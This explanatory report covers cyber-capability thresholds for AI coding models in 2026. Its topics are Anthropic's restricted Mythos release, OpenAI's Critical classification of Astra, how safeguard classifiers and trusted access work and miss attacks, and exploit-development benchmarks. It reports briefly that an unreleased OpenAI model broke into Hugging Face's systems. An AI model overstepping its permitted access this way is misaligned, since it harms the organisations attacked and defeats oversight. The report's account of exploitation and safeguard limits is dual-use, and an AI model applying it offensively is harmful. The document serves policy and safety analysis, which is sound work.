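# Cyber-capability thresholds and the release of AI coding models

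## Why coding skill became a reason to restrict a release

A cyber-capability threshold is a stated level of skill at attacking computer systems. Once an AI model reaches that level, its developer or a government requires stronger safeguards, a review, or a short list of approved users before the model is released to customers. In 2026, these thresholds began to shape how companies release coding models, which are language models that write, test and repair software. Models that get better at programming also tend to get better at breaking into programs.

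Anthropic withheld one of its Claude models from general release in April 2026, largely because of its skill at cyberattacks. In June, the US government suspended access to two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Since then, developers in the United States and China have released models whose cyberattack skills they deliberately reduced or chose not to develop fully.

### One flaw, from discovery to attack

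A programmer might write a photo-sharing program that reserves memory for 200-character captions, but forget to make the program check each caption's length. The mistake could go unnoticed for years if nobody writes a longer caption.

Then someone reading the code notices that line, wonders what a caption of five thousand characters would do, and tries one. The extra text spills into memory that the program was using for something else, and the program crashes. Finding a software flaw that somebody could abuse is called vulnerability discovery. None of these steps is unique to attackers, since a programmer investigating a complaint that the app crashes on certain pictures would read the same code, make the same guess and run the same test.

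The repair is short. The programmer adds a check on the length, makes sure ordinary captions still work, and publishes an update. But the update protects a computer only once its owner installs it, and until then anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the flaw was.

An attacker usually wants more than a crash, such as other people's private photographs or control of the server. Exploit development is the work of turning a known flaw into working code that gives an attacker control or access. Here it would mean learning what sits in memory beside the caption and shaping the overflow so that the program does what the attacker wants instead of crashing. Modern systems have defences against this, so the attacker may need further flaws to get past them. The work is slow and exacting, but it is still programming, because it involves working out precisely what code does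 and debugging many failed attempts.

An attack needs both abilities, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out, and a model can be much better at one than the other. Defenders also use exploits. A team with a thousand suspected flaws and few people to check them can use a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. People in the field call a skill or a request dual use when it serves both defence and attack, and almost everything in the story of the caption is dual use.

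### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In March 2026 Anthropic described its best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared Opus 4.6 with its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning.

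According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the formal version of the Firefox test leaves out the browser's sandbox and other layers of defence, and nearly every success exploited the same two flaws, which Firefox's makers had already fixed. The test therefore shows a large jump between two models under equal conditions, but it does not measure the odds of breaking into an up-to-date browser.

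Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Outsiders cannot check that against the training data, part of which is private, but a later model is consistent with the claim. Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks either, and it still outperformed its predecessor at them. If the skill came from specific training in hacking, a developer could drop that training and lose little else. But if it develops along with programming skill, the developer has to suppress it separately, which may make the model worse at programming.

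On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The terms allowed only security work. Within that limit, Anthropic monitored for misuse but did not block requests, because a filter that stopped exploit development would also have stopped the defenders.

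OpenAI had already held back a language model in February 2019, when it declined to publish the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to generate fake news. It published the model that November, when the harm had not appeared. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry then settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then selling it. Anthropic departed from that practice with better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. It could point to flaws that software maintainers had since patched, including a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security.

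Anthropic's decision to restrict the release was a judgement about one model, and no threshold forced it. The company stated in the system card that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. The model's ability to develop exploits weighed heavily in the decision. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most concerned to see the model turn flaws into the pieces of an attack and then join them into a complete one.

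Sceptics suspected Anthropic of marketing. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a number of cyber tests, and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and mostly agreed with Anthropic about exploits. It combined some fifteen tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. It also found that part of the confusion came from comparisons that used an early, weaker version of the model.

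Epoch AI was less sure about the model's skill at discovering flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws reported at 21 organisations rose to 262% above its 2025 level, but Project Glasswing had also brought in a large amount of money to search for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The case for withholding the model therefore rests mainly on its skill at exploiting flaws.

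The restriction gained time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, dated 2 June 2026, reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations to the project and predicted that many rivals would have similar models within six to twelve months. Less than four months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that comparable models had arrived. Its example was a Chinese open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

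### Three ways to be below a line

Both companies and governments set cyber-capability thresholds. A US executive order uses the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose advanced cyber capabilities qualify it for voluntary government access before release. That access allows a pre-release review, in which a government body tests the model before the developer offers it widely. A claim that a model is below a threshold can mean quite different things, whoever set the threshold.

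Some developers have tried to limit a model's cyber skills during training. A week after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was less capable at cyber than Mythos Preview, and said it had experimented with selectively reducing those abilities during training. The Beijing company Moonshot AI went further on 24 October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If a model lacks an ability, clever prompting can't draw it out, but honest security testers can't use it either, even if they have credentials.

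Claude Fable 5 was below the threshold in a different sense, because it had the skill but Anthropic kept users from accessing it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on 9 June that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to any customer but routed certain cyber requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It released Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

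An arrangement like this depends on a safeguard classifier, a separate automated system that watches requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had sorted requests into three groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, which hardly anyone needs for a good reason;
- high-risk dual use, such as exploit development;
- ordinary dual use, such as looking for flaws.

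In later general-access models with strong cyber skill it planned to block the prohibited uses and most of the high-risk ones.

Classifiers make mistakes in both directions. When the owner of the photo program asks why long captions crash it, she may look like somebody searching for a way in, and blocking her harmless request would be a false positive. If a classifier misses a harmful request, the attacker gets the model's full skill, because blocking requests doesn't remove that skill from the model. Developers reduce false positives for defenders through trusted access, a programme that lifts some blocks for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI applied a similar restriction to a whole model in November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber at first to a small number of approved customers, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.

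Building good classifiers also takes time. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level skill to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It launched Fable 5 one week later. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had postponed its newest model because its misuse classifiers were not yet up to standard.

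Finally, a model may simply be weaker than the strongest model of the day, with nothing removed or blocked. Results from the UK's AI Security Institute show how quickly that ranking changes. The institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. On 1 December it published results from its hardest range, a well-defended company network called Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models an easier start than the institute intended. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the test measured the models' underlying skill rather than what an ordinary customer could get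 them to do.

GPT-5.6 Sol is as capable as it was before the Astra models existed, but it now ranks further below the strongest models. A rule that restricts only the strongest model would stop restricting each model as soon as a better one arrives, however dangerous the older model remains. A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because it would restrict more and more ordinary models as they improve. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as seeing no evidence that the acceleration since April will slow.

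A model can be below a threshold in more than one of these ways. Opus 4.7 had less cyber skill than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic experimented with reducing that skill during training and added new safeguards.

### Why sell the weaker model?

A company usually sells the best model it has, and people who pay for a programming model want one that catches their bugs. This section considers when a developer would choose to sell a model that is weaker at cyber tasks than it could be.

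One possible reason to limit a model's cyber capability is that ordinary users then face fewer restrictions. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Reuters reported that the model was less capable of exploiting flaws than the company's best and that its safeguards were accordingly less restrictive than Fable 5's. Another possible reason is to avoid government intervention. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic had deliberately not trained Opus 5 on exploits and hoped this meant the US government "won't shut it down". This is an outsider's guess, and the Anthropic passage he quotes doesn't mention a regulator. Moonshot's stated reason was that it did not want to publish open weights that would push the limit of cyber capability further. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, discuss Moonshot's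 decision alongside a Chinese government proposal to ban the export of such tools.

The main events of 2026, in order:

- 24 February: Anthropic puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview into internal use.
- 7 April: Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general release and announces Project Glasswing.
- 9 June: Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5; the US government suspends both later that month.
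- 24 July: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5, which is well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws.
- 24 October: Moonshot AI announces Kimi K3.1 Pro, with cyber-related data removed from its training.
- 1 December: The UK's AI Security Institute reports that two OpenAI models solved its hardest cyber range.

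## How developers define cyber thresholds and what crossing one requires

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview although no written threshold required it to. OpenAI has written thresholds for cyber capability, and in September 2026 it announced that a model had crossed the higher one. Google DeepMind also has a threshold, but defines it so differently that a model could be above OpenAI's threshold and below Google DeepMind's.

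### The wording of each threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that now keep attackers from scaling up their attacks. It can do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets (systems with sensible defences) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

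A model is Critical if, given the right tools, it can build working exploits for zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. Zero-days are flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

OpenAI based its High and Critical thresholds on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model would add to existing dangers, while a Critical one would introduce a danger with no ready precedent.

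Google DeepMind has a single level, "Cyber uplift level 1". Uplift is how much a model adds to what people could do without it. A model reaches the level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's wording dates from September 2025, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues still used that version when they compared it with OpenAI's in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026). They point out that a model can have the skills to reach OpenAI's High level before it adds enough expected harm to reach Google DeepMind's level.

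Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed the automation of sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk, but left the exact threshold and the safeguards for later. Anterola and colleagues report that version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber skills and publishes the results in its system cards, but these tests are separate from the policy's formal thresholds, and no result commits the company in advance to any action.

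| Threshold | What skill counts | Against what targets | How much human help | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automating whole attacks, or finding and exploiting useful flaws | Reasonably hardened systems, or software with flaws of operational value | Little, though the wording does not exclude a human operator | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
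| OpenAI, Critical | Building zero-day exploits of all severities, or devising and carrying out novel attacks | Many hardened critical systems, or other hardened targets | None, or only a broad goal | Safeguards during development too; a halt to development until OpenAI has specified a standard for them |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Not specified | Not specified | Further scrutiny or safeguards |
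| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No formal threshold | None | None | No automatic consequence; system cards report test results |

### From test scores to a decision

Before selling a new coding model, OpenAI starts with automated tests to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company tests a version that almost never refuses, on its strongest settings and with the best supporting software it has. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. It treats even a careful result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

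The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask human experts or outside testers to study it more closely. It considers other evidence besides the scores, including how much it trusts the tests.

When tests are inconclusive about whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI takes precautions as though it might have. In 2025, it treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the same approach to cyber skill. The framework also commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

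This "cannot rule out" rule becomes stricter as models solve nearly every problem in the existing tests. Those tests can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, so a developer that follows the rule has to find a harder test or accept the higher classification.

If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI's staff write a second report. It lists how the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each harm, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. To address the risk of misuse by customers, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get the model to use its dangerous skill, that its monitors will catch an abuser in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The advisory group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

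This procedure does not require OpenAI to reduce the model's skill. OpenAI writes in the framework's change log that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". But a model that stays below High needs no cyber safeguards report, and smaller or adapted versions of it ordinarily need no extra measures unless their skill jumps. Such rules give a developer a practical reason to keep a coding model's cyber skill down, although OpenAI does not cite this reason.

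### Three OpenAI models

Before any of its models had reached High, OpenAI expected them to. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that the company was planning as though each new model could reach that level. Scores on one hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

In February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High for cyber skill as a precaution, the first launch it had handled this way. Results from a cyber range suggest that the precaution came early. In ten attempts at a 32-step attack, the model completed about eleven steps on average and never finished. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI classed as High in April, finished in two of ten attempts, so the High level covers models of quite different strength.

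OpenAI said in June that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross its threshold. It must have meant the Critical threshold, because *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company's earlier systems ranked as High. The June statement therefore did not mean that the model was too weak to need safeguards. The US government also limited the model's customers, even though the model stayed below Critical.

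GPT-6 Astra went through the whole procedure in less than a month. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It stressed that the assessment was preliminary and not yet a classification, but it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. These rules covered isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's parameters.

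Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a further reason for urgency, reporting that a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run.

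On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI released it on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and said its protections had been significantly strengthened. These included training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber skills would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

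It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its 2025 framework, which calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused part of the work, improved its safeguards and went ahead. The 2025 text does not contain such a standard, though OpenAI may have settled on one internally, so readers cannot tell from the text whether Astra's safeguards met it. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the document in August 2026, when Astra was close to release.

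That rewrite does not appear to have replaced the 2025 text by December, but OpenAI has added to the text in the meantime. In May it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own risk tiers for cyber offence and explains how the company's practices fit European and Californian law. OpenAI (2026) still described the older framework as the foundation. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to document the risks of a frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before employees could use it outside research and another before it could reach customers. A company that works this way may stop or delay a highly skilled model well before launch, so the classification affects the people training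 the model as well as those selling it.

### What the industry agrees on

The Frontier Model Forum published its report in February 2026, after discussions among experts from its member companies. It found that the companies' thresholds mostly cover two situations: a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it carries out a whole attack without human intervention. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-days as an important marker, and several ask whether the model can get into well-protected systems.

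The members also agree that no single test should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. They look for several signs together, such as planning an attack, finding a zero-day, writing complex malware and moving through a network after breaking in. The forum's list of cyber benchmarks its members cite includes some evidence that isn't specific to hacking, such as SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair ordinary software.

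The consensus is loose, and the forum concedes that nobody has defined "significant" help or settled what counts as state-of-the-art security. Most frameworks focus on novices and include little about expert, well-funded attackers, who could do the most harm. Members' thresholds have not stayed stable either. The forum's table includes Anthropic's cyber category, which the company dropped later the same month.

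Some developers outside the forum have been more exact, and others less. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that the coding company Magic had put numbers in its threshold, such as a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker pays to discover new zero-days. xAI had no cyber threshold and relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests.

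The forum says companies must weigh the benefits to defenders, because many cyber skills are dual use. It describes trusted-access programmes as one way to keep those benefits, but warns that small organisations may fail the vetting and that the best defensive tools may reach only those with plenty of resources. It offers no method for weighing a thousand repaired flaws against one serious attack, and leaves that judgement to a wider group, including security experts and policymakers.

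### Two attempts at a firmer line

Anterola and colleagues propose a series of minimum thresholds that every company would share and outsiders could check. The lowest covers multi-step attacks, the next covers the independent discovery of flaws, and the highest covers independent attacks on hardened targets. A company could set stricter limits of its own, but it would have to add safeguards by the time a model reached a shared threshold.

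The lowest floor uses the same 32-step range that GPT-5.3-Codex never completed. Testers would fix in advance the number of attempts, the supporting software and a limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of complete attacks was distinguishable from zero. The rule has to include the token limit because models get further when they can use more tokens, and the researchers saw no sign of that levelling off.

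GPT-5.5, with two complete attacks in ten, and Mythos Preview, with six, would both have crossed this shared floor. Anterola and colleagues emphasize this comparison because Mythos Preview, the stronger model, triggered no formal procedure at Anthropic, while GPT-5.5 did trigger one at OpenAI.

The proposal's statistical test is meant to keep one lucky run from triggering action, but it would not. The rule is to act only if the lower end of a range of plausible success rates is above zero. With the Clopper–Pearson interval, the method the proposal names, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once, so one success in ten attempts would be enough. The test can also miss a real capability, since a model that succeeds once in twenty attempts on average will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. More attempts would make such a miss less likely, but they cost money.

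OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High although the model had completed no attacks on the range, so a company that waited for the shared floor would have added safeguards a model or two later than OpenAI did. That delay is consistent with calling the floor a minimum, but OpenAI's earlier decision weakens the researchers' claim that the first complete attacks mark the point where OpenAI itself saw a threshold.

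The researchers do not think their floor could settle a release by itself, and their model of harm shows why. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They calculate this with and without the AI model, then scale the difference by how widely the developer releases the model.

Suppose criminals attempt an attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $100,000. The expected harm is $2 million a year. A new model then doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, which increases the expected harm by $4 million, to $6 million. If the developer restricts access so that only a tenth of that misuse remains possible, the added harm falls to $400,000, even though the model's score on a cyber range stays the same.

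For real attacks, the researchers estimate that openly selling a model at Mythos Preview's level would add about $68 billion a year in harm. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under open sale. These figures are rough because they rest on a $500 billion estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime, which could be several times too high or too low, and on the researchers' guesses about how well access controls work. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, and the estimate doesn't account for defenders using AI themselves. Even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from common crimes, about $18 billion would remain. The estimate is more useful for comparing open and restricted releases than for predicting the dollar cost of either.

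Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose estimating risk with a Bayesian network, which assigns a probability to each factor that affects an outcome and records how the factors influence one another. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. A model might help them write more convincing messages, choose victims better or send far more messages, while AI filters might catch more of the messages. New evidence about one factor changes the network's estimates for the others. If a trial showed that filters stop most of a model's messages, the estimated harm would fall even though the model writes as well as before.

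The network's estimate of harm is more relevant to a release decision than a skill test result, but it requires much more data, including facts about criminals and defenders that no test of a model can supply. The phishing example covers one kind of crime, and Jackson and colleagues do not propose a single definitive threshold. Even if the network were reliable, it would produce only a probability of harm. Somebody would still have to decide what probability is acceptable and how much weight to give the benefits to programmers and defenders.

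### The company as its own judge

After the Astra announcement, the Michael Dukakis Institute, an advocacy group that promotes a public registry of AI capabilities, objected that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". It credited the company with disclosing more than it had to, but complained that outsiders cannot tell what the label would mean for another developer's model.

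Vague wording makes the problem worse. A critique of the 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that High depends on "automating" attacks, so a model might make human attackers far more effective without qualifying. It also considers the Critical threshold extremely high and finds it unclear how much proof of a safeguard's strength would suffice. Anterola and colleagues worry that a company with a weak or uncheckable threshold puts commercial pressure on its rivals to loosen theirs. California's law on frontier models does little to prevent this. It penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for missing a shared standard, so it cannot penalise a developer for breaking a threshold the developer has deleted.

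OpenAI's framework addresses some of this. In it, the company promises to publish its test results and its reasons for major releases, and lets employees report violations. It also promises outside testing, but only when it thinks a release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". In August it made a stronger commitment for Astra, promising to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test it before release. Under the framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

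Astra's classification is some evidence that companies don't always grade themselves leniently. OpenAI gave its flagship model its most serious label and delayed valuable work before it was certain. But it then judged its own safeguards sufficient and released the model two days after announcing the classification. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat the skill tests, but to check the safeguards they would need to know how often impostors pass the vetting and how often monitors miss misuse. Anterola and colleagues found no body with the power to make companies provide those figures for a shared standard.

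## Measuring how far below the line a model is

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and reported that it was better at cyber tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 but not as good as Claude Mythos 5. How far it falls short of Mythos 5 depends on the test and the measure. In one test in Anthropic's system card, Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 on one measure but has fewer than a third as many successes on another. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own tests and found Opus 5 and Mythos 5 about equally capable.

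A single score can't show how far a model is below a threshold. Readers also need to know what the model did to earn the score and how much help it had.

### How the tests work

The tests that Anthropic and the institute use cover different parts of an attack, from finding a flaw to crossing a whole network.

Only OSS-Fuzz, a test Anthropic developed internally, starts with the search for a flaw. It uses about 830 entry points (places where a tester can feed input to a program) in 228 open-source projects. The model gets an up-to-date copy of the software and an entry point, but no hint about what might be wrong. It has to find a flaw and exploit it as far as it can. A crash earns 0.2, and the score rises in steps of 0.2 as the model shows more control over the program's memory. The top score of 1.0 means the model can redirect what the program does next.

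In the Firefox 147 test, the model starts with crashes that the older Claude Opus 4.6 found, sorted into 50 groups. It has to work out which crashes are useful and build an exploit that copies a secret file. A working exploit scores 1 and partial control scores 0.5. Each group gets five trials, for a total of 250. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, as did the earlier test of Claude Mythos Preview.

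Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, built a harder test from 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The model gets the flawed version, a short description and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it has nothing to discover. V8's defences stay on, including its own sandbox. The score consists of 16 flags in five tiers:

- reaching the flawed code;
- triggering the flaw;
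- gaining some control inside the sandbox;
- extending that control beyond the sandbox;
- redirecting the program and running code of the attacker's choice, which in a browser is like taking over a whole tab.

A program checks each flag three times with fresh random values, so a model can't pass by claiming success or by reusing a number that worked once. Every model gets 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley rejected a spending limit because it would penalise expensive models, and a time limit because it would penalise models on slow servers.

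*ExploitGym* (2026) introduced a broader test of the same skill. The version in the Opus 5 card has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has either two or six hours to run unauthorised code and retrieve a secret.

Models sometimes get in through a different flaw from the one they were given, so an AI judge checks whether each success used the intended one. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model that had taken the test, which is a weak check. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. The lower number is fairer for comparing models on the same task, but the higher one may be more relevant to risk, since an attacker can use any flaw that works.

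CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, measures how well a model plans across a whole operation. The model works through dependent stages in a simulated network, with monitoring that responds and simulated employees, some more careful than others. It has to choose between routes, obey constraints and recover from its mistakes. Irregular keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data. Anthropic ran nine of them and reported the average share solved.

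The institute's cyber ranges also involve many steps. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network, which GPT-5.3-Codex never finished. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. "Doing Life" is a similar network with basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. The institute limits each attempt to 100 million tokens, counts complete attacks and records how many steps a model finished.

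### Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on the same tests

The Opus 5 card gives results for three models under the same conditions. The last column of the table shows Opus 5's result divided by Mythos 5's.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 as a share of Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any finding | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
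| Firefox, trials with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 97% |
| Firefox, complete exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 | 59% |
| ExploitBench, average flags out of 16, with encouragement to continue | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 94% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, share solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 72% |

On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 by 1% on one measure and by 69% on another. The gap is small on measures that give credit for partial progress and larger on those that count only complete exploits. The Firefox trials show that Opus 5 falls behind in turning partial control into a complete exploit. It succeeded in 60% of the trials where it gained partial control, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8.

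Counting only complete exploits magnifies small differences in how well models handle each step. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete about 0.6% of its attempts, one at 87% will complete about 25%, and one at 89% will complete about 31%. These rates are close to the ExploitBench results, in which Opus 4.8 completed 0.5% of its runs, Opus 5 24% and Mythos 5 32%, although real exploits don't consist of ten equally hard steps.

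Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* repeated this conclusion and traced it to the OSS-Fuzz results. Anthropic also drew it from the Firefox results, which support it less well. The model receives the crashes at the start of the Firefox test, so partial control is an early stage of exploitation and only weak evidence of its ability to find flaws.

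The OSS-Fuzz evidence on discovery also has a weakness. In September, Anthropic tested the newer Claude Mythos 5.1, which built more complete exploits than Opus 5 or Mythos 5 but had a finding on 78.7% of targets, slightly below Opus 5. Three models of clearly different strength thus scored within about a point of one another, which suggests that this measure no longer separates strong models. Opus 5 may match Mythos 5 at discovery, or a harder test might reveal a difference.

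The counts of complete OSS-Fuzz exploits are small. If Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 4 and 13 would still happen by chance about one time in twenty. The Firefox counts, 131 and 221, are much larger, but they come from repeated trials on the same 50 groups of crashes. Mythos Preview's successes on its version of the test nearly all used the same two flaws. If that is also true here, the difference between the Firefox counts depends mostly on how well each model handles a couple of flaws.

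Of the three, ExploitBench gives the firmest evidence on exploit development because it covers 41 flaws with the defences on. Opus 5 completed three quarters as many exploits as Mythos 5. The gap would be smaller for an attacker, who can retry. If every flaw were equally hard, five tries would give Opus 5 about a 75% chance of at least one success and Mythos 5 about 86%. Both chances are lower than that because each model fails on some flaws however often it tries, but retrying still narrows the gap.

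### Why the UK institute saw almost no gap

The UK institute tested early versions of Opus 5 and found that they "performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview". Opus 5 finished "The Last Ones" in eight of ten attempts. The institute judged all three models similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security, once they had access.

This can be true even though Opus 5 is worse at building exploits. The ranges contain weaknesses that are common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A model can cross one of these networks by finding and combining such weaknesses, without solving the kind of problem that V8 presents.

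That explanation is incomplete, because CyScenarioBench also tests long operations, and on it Opus 5 solved only 72% as much as Mythos 5. CyScenarioBench's responsive monitoring and simulated employees may require skills that the UK ranges don't. The ranges may also be too coarse to show a moderate gap, because eight successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

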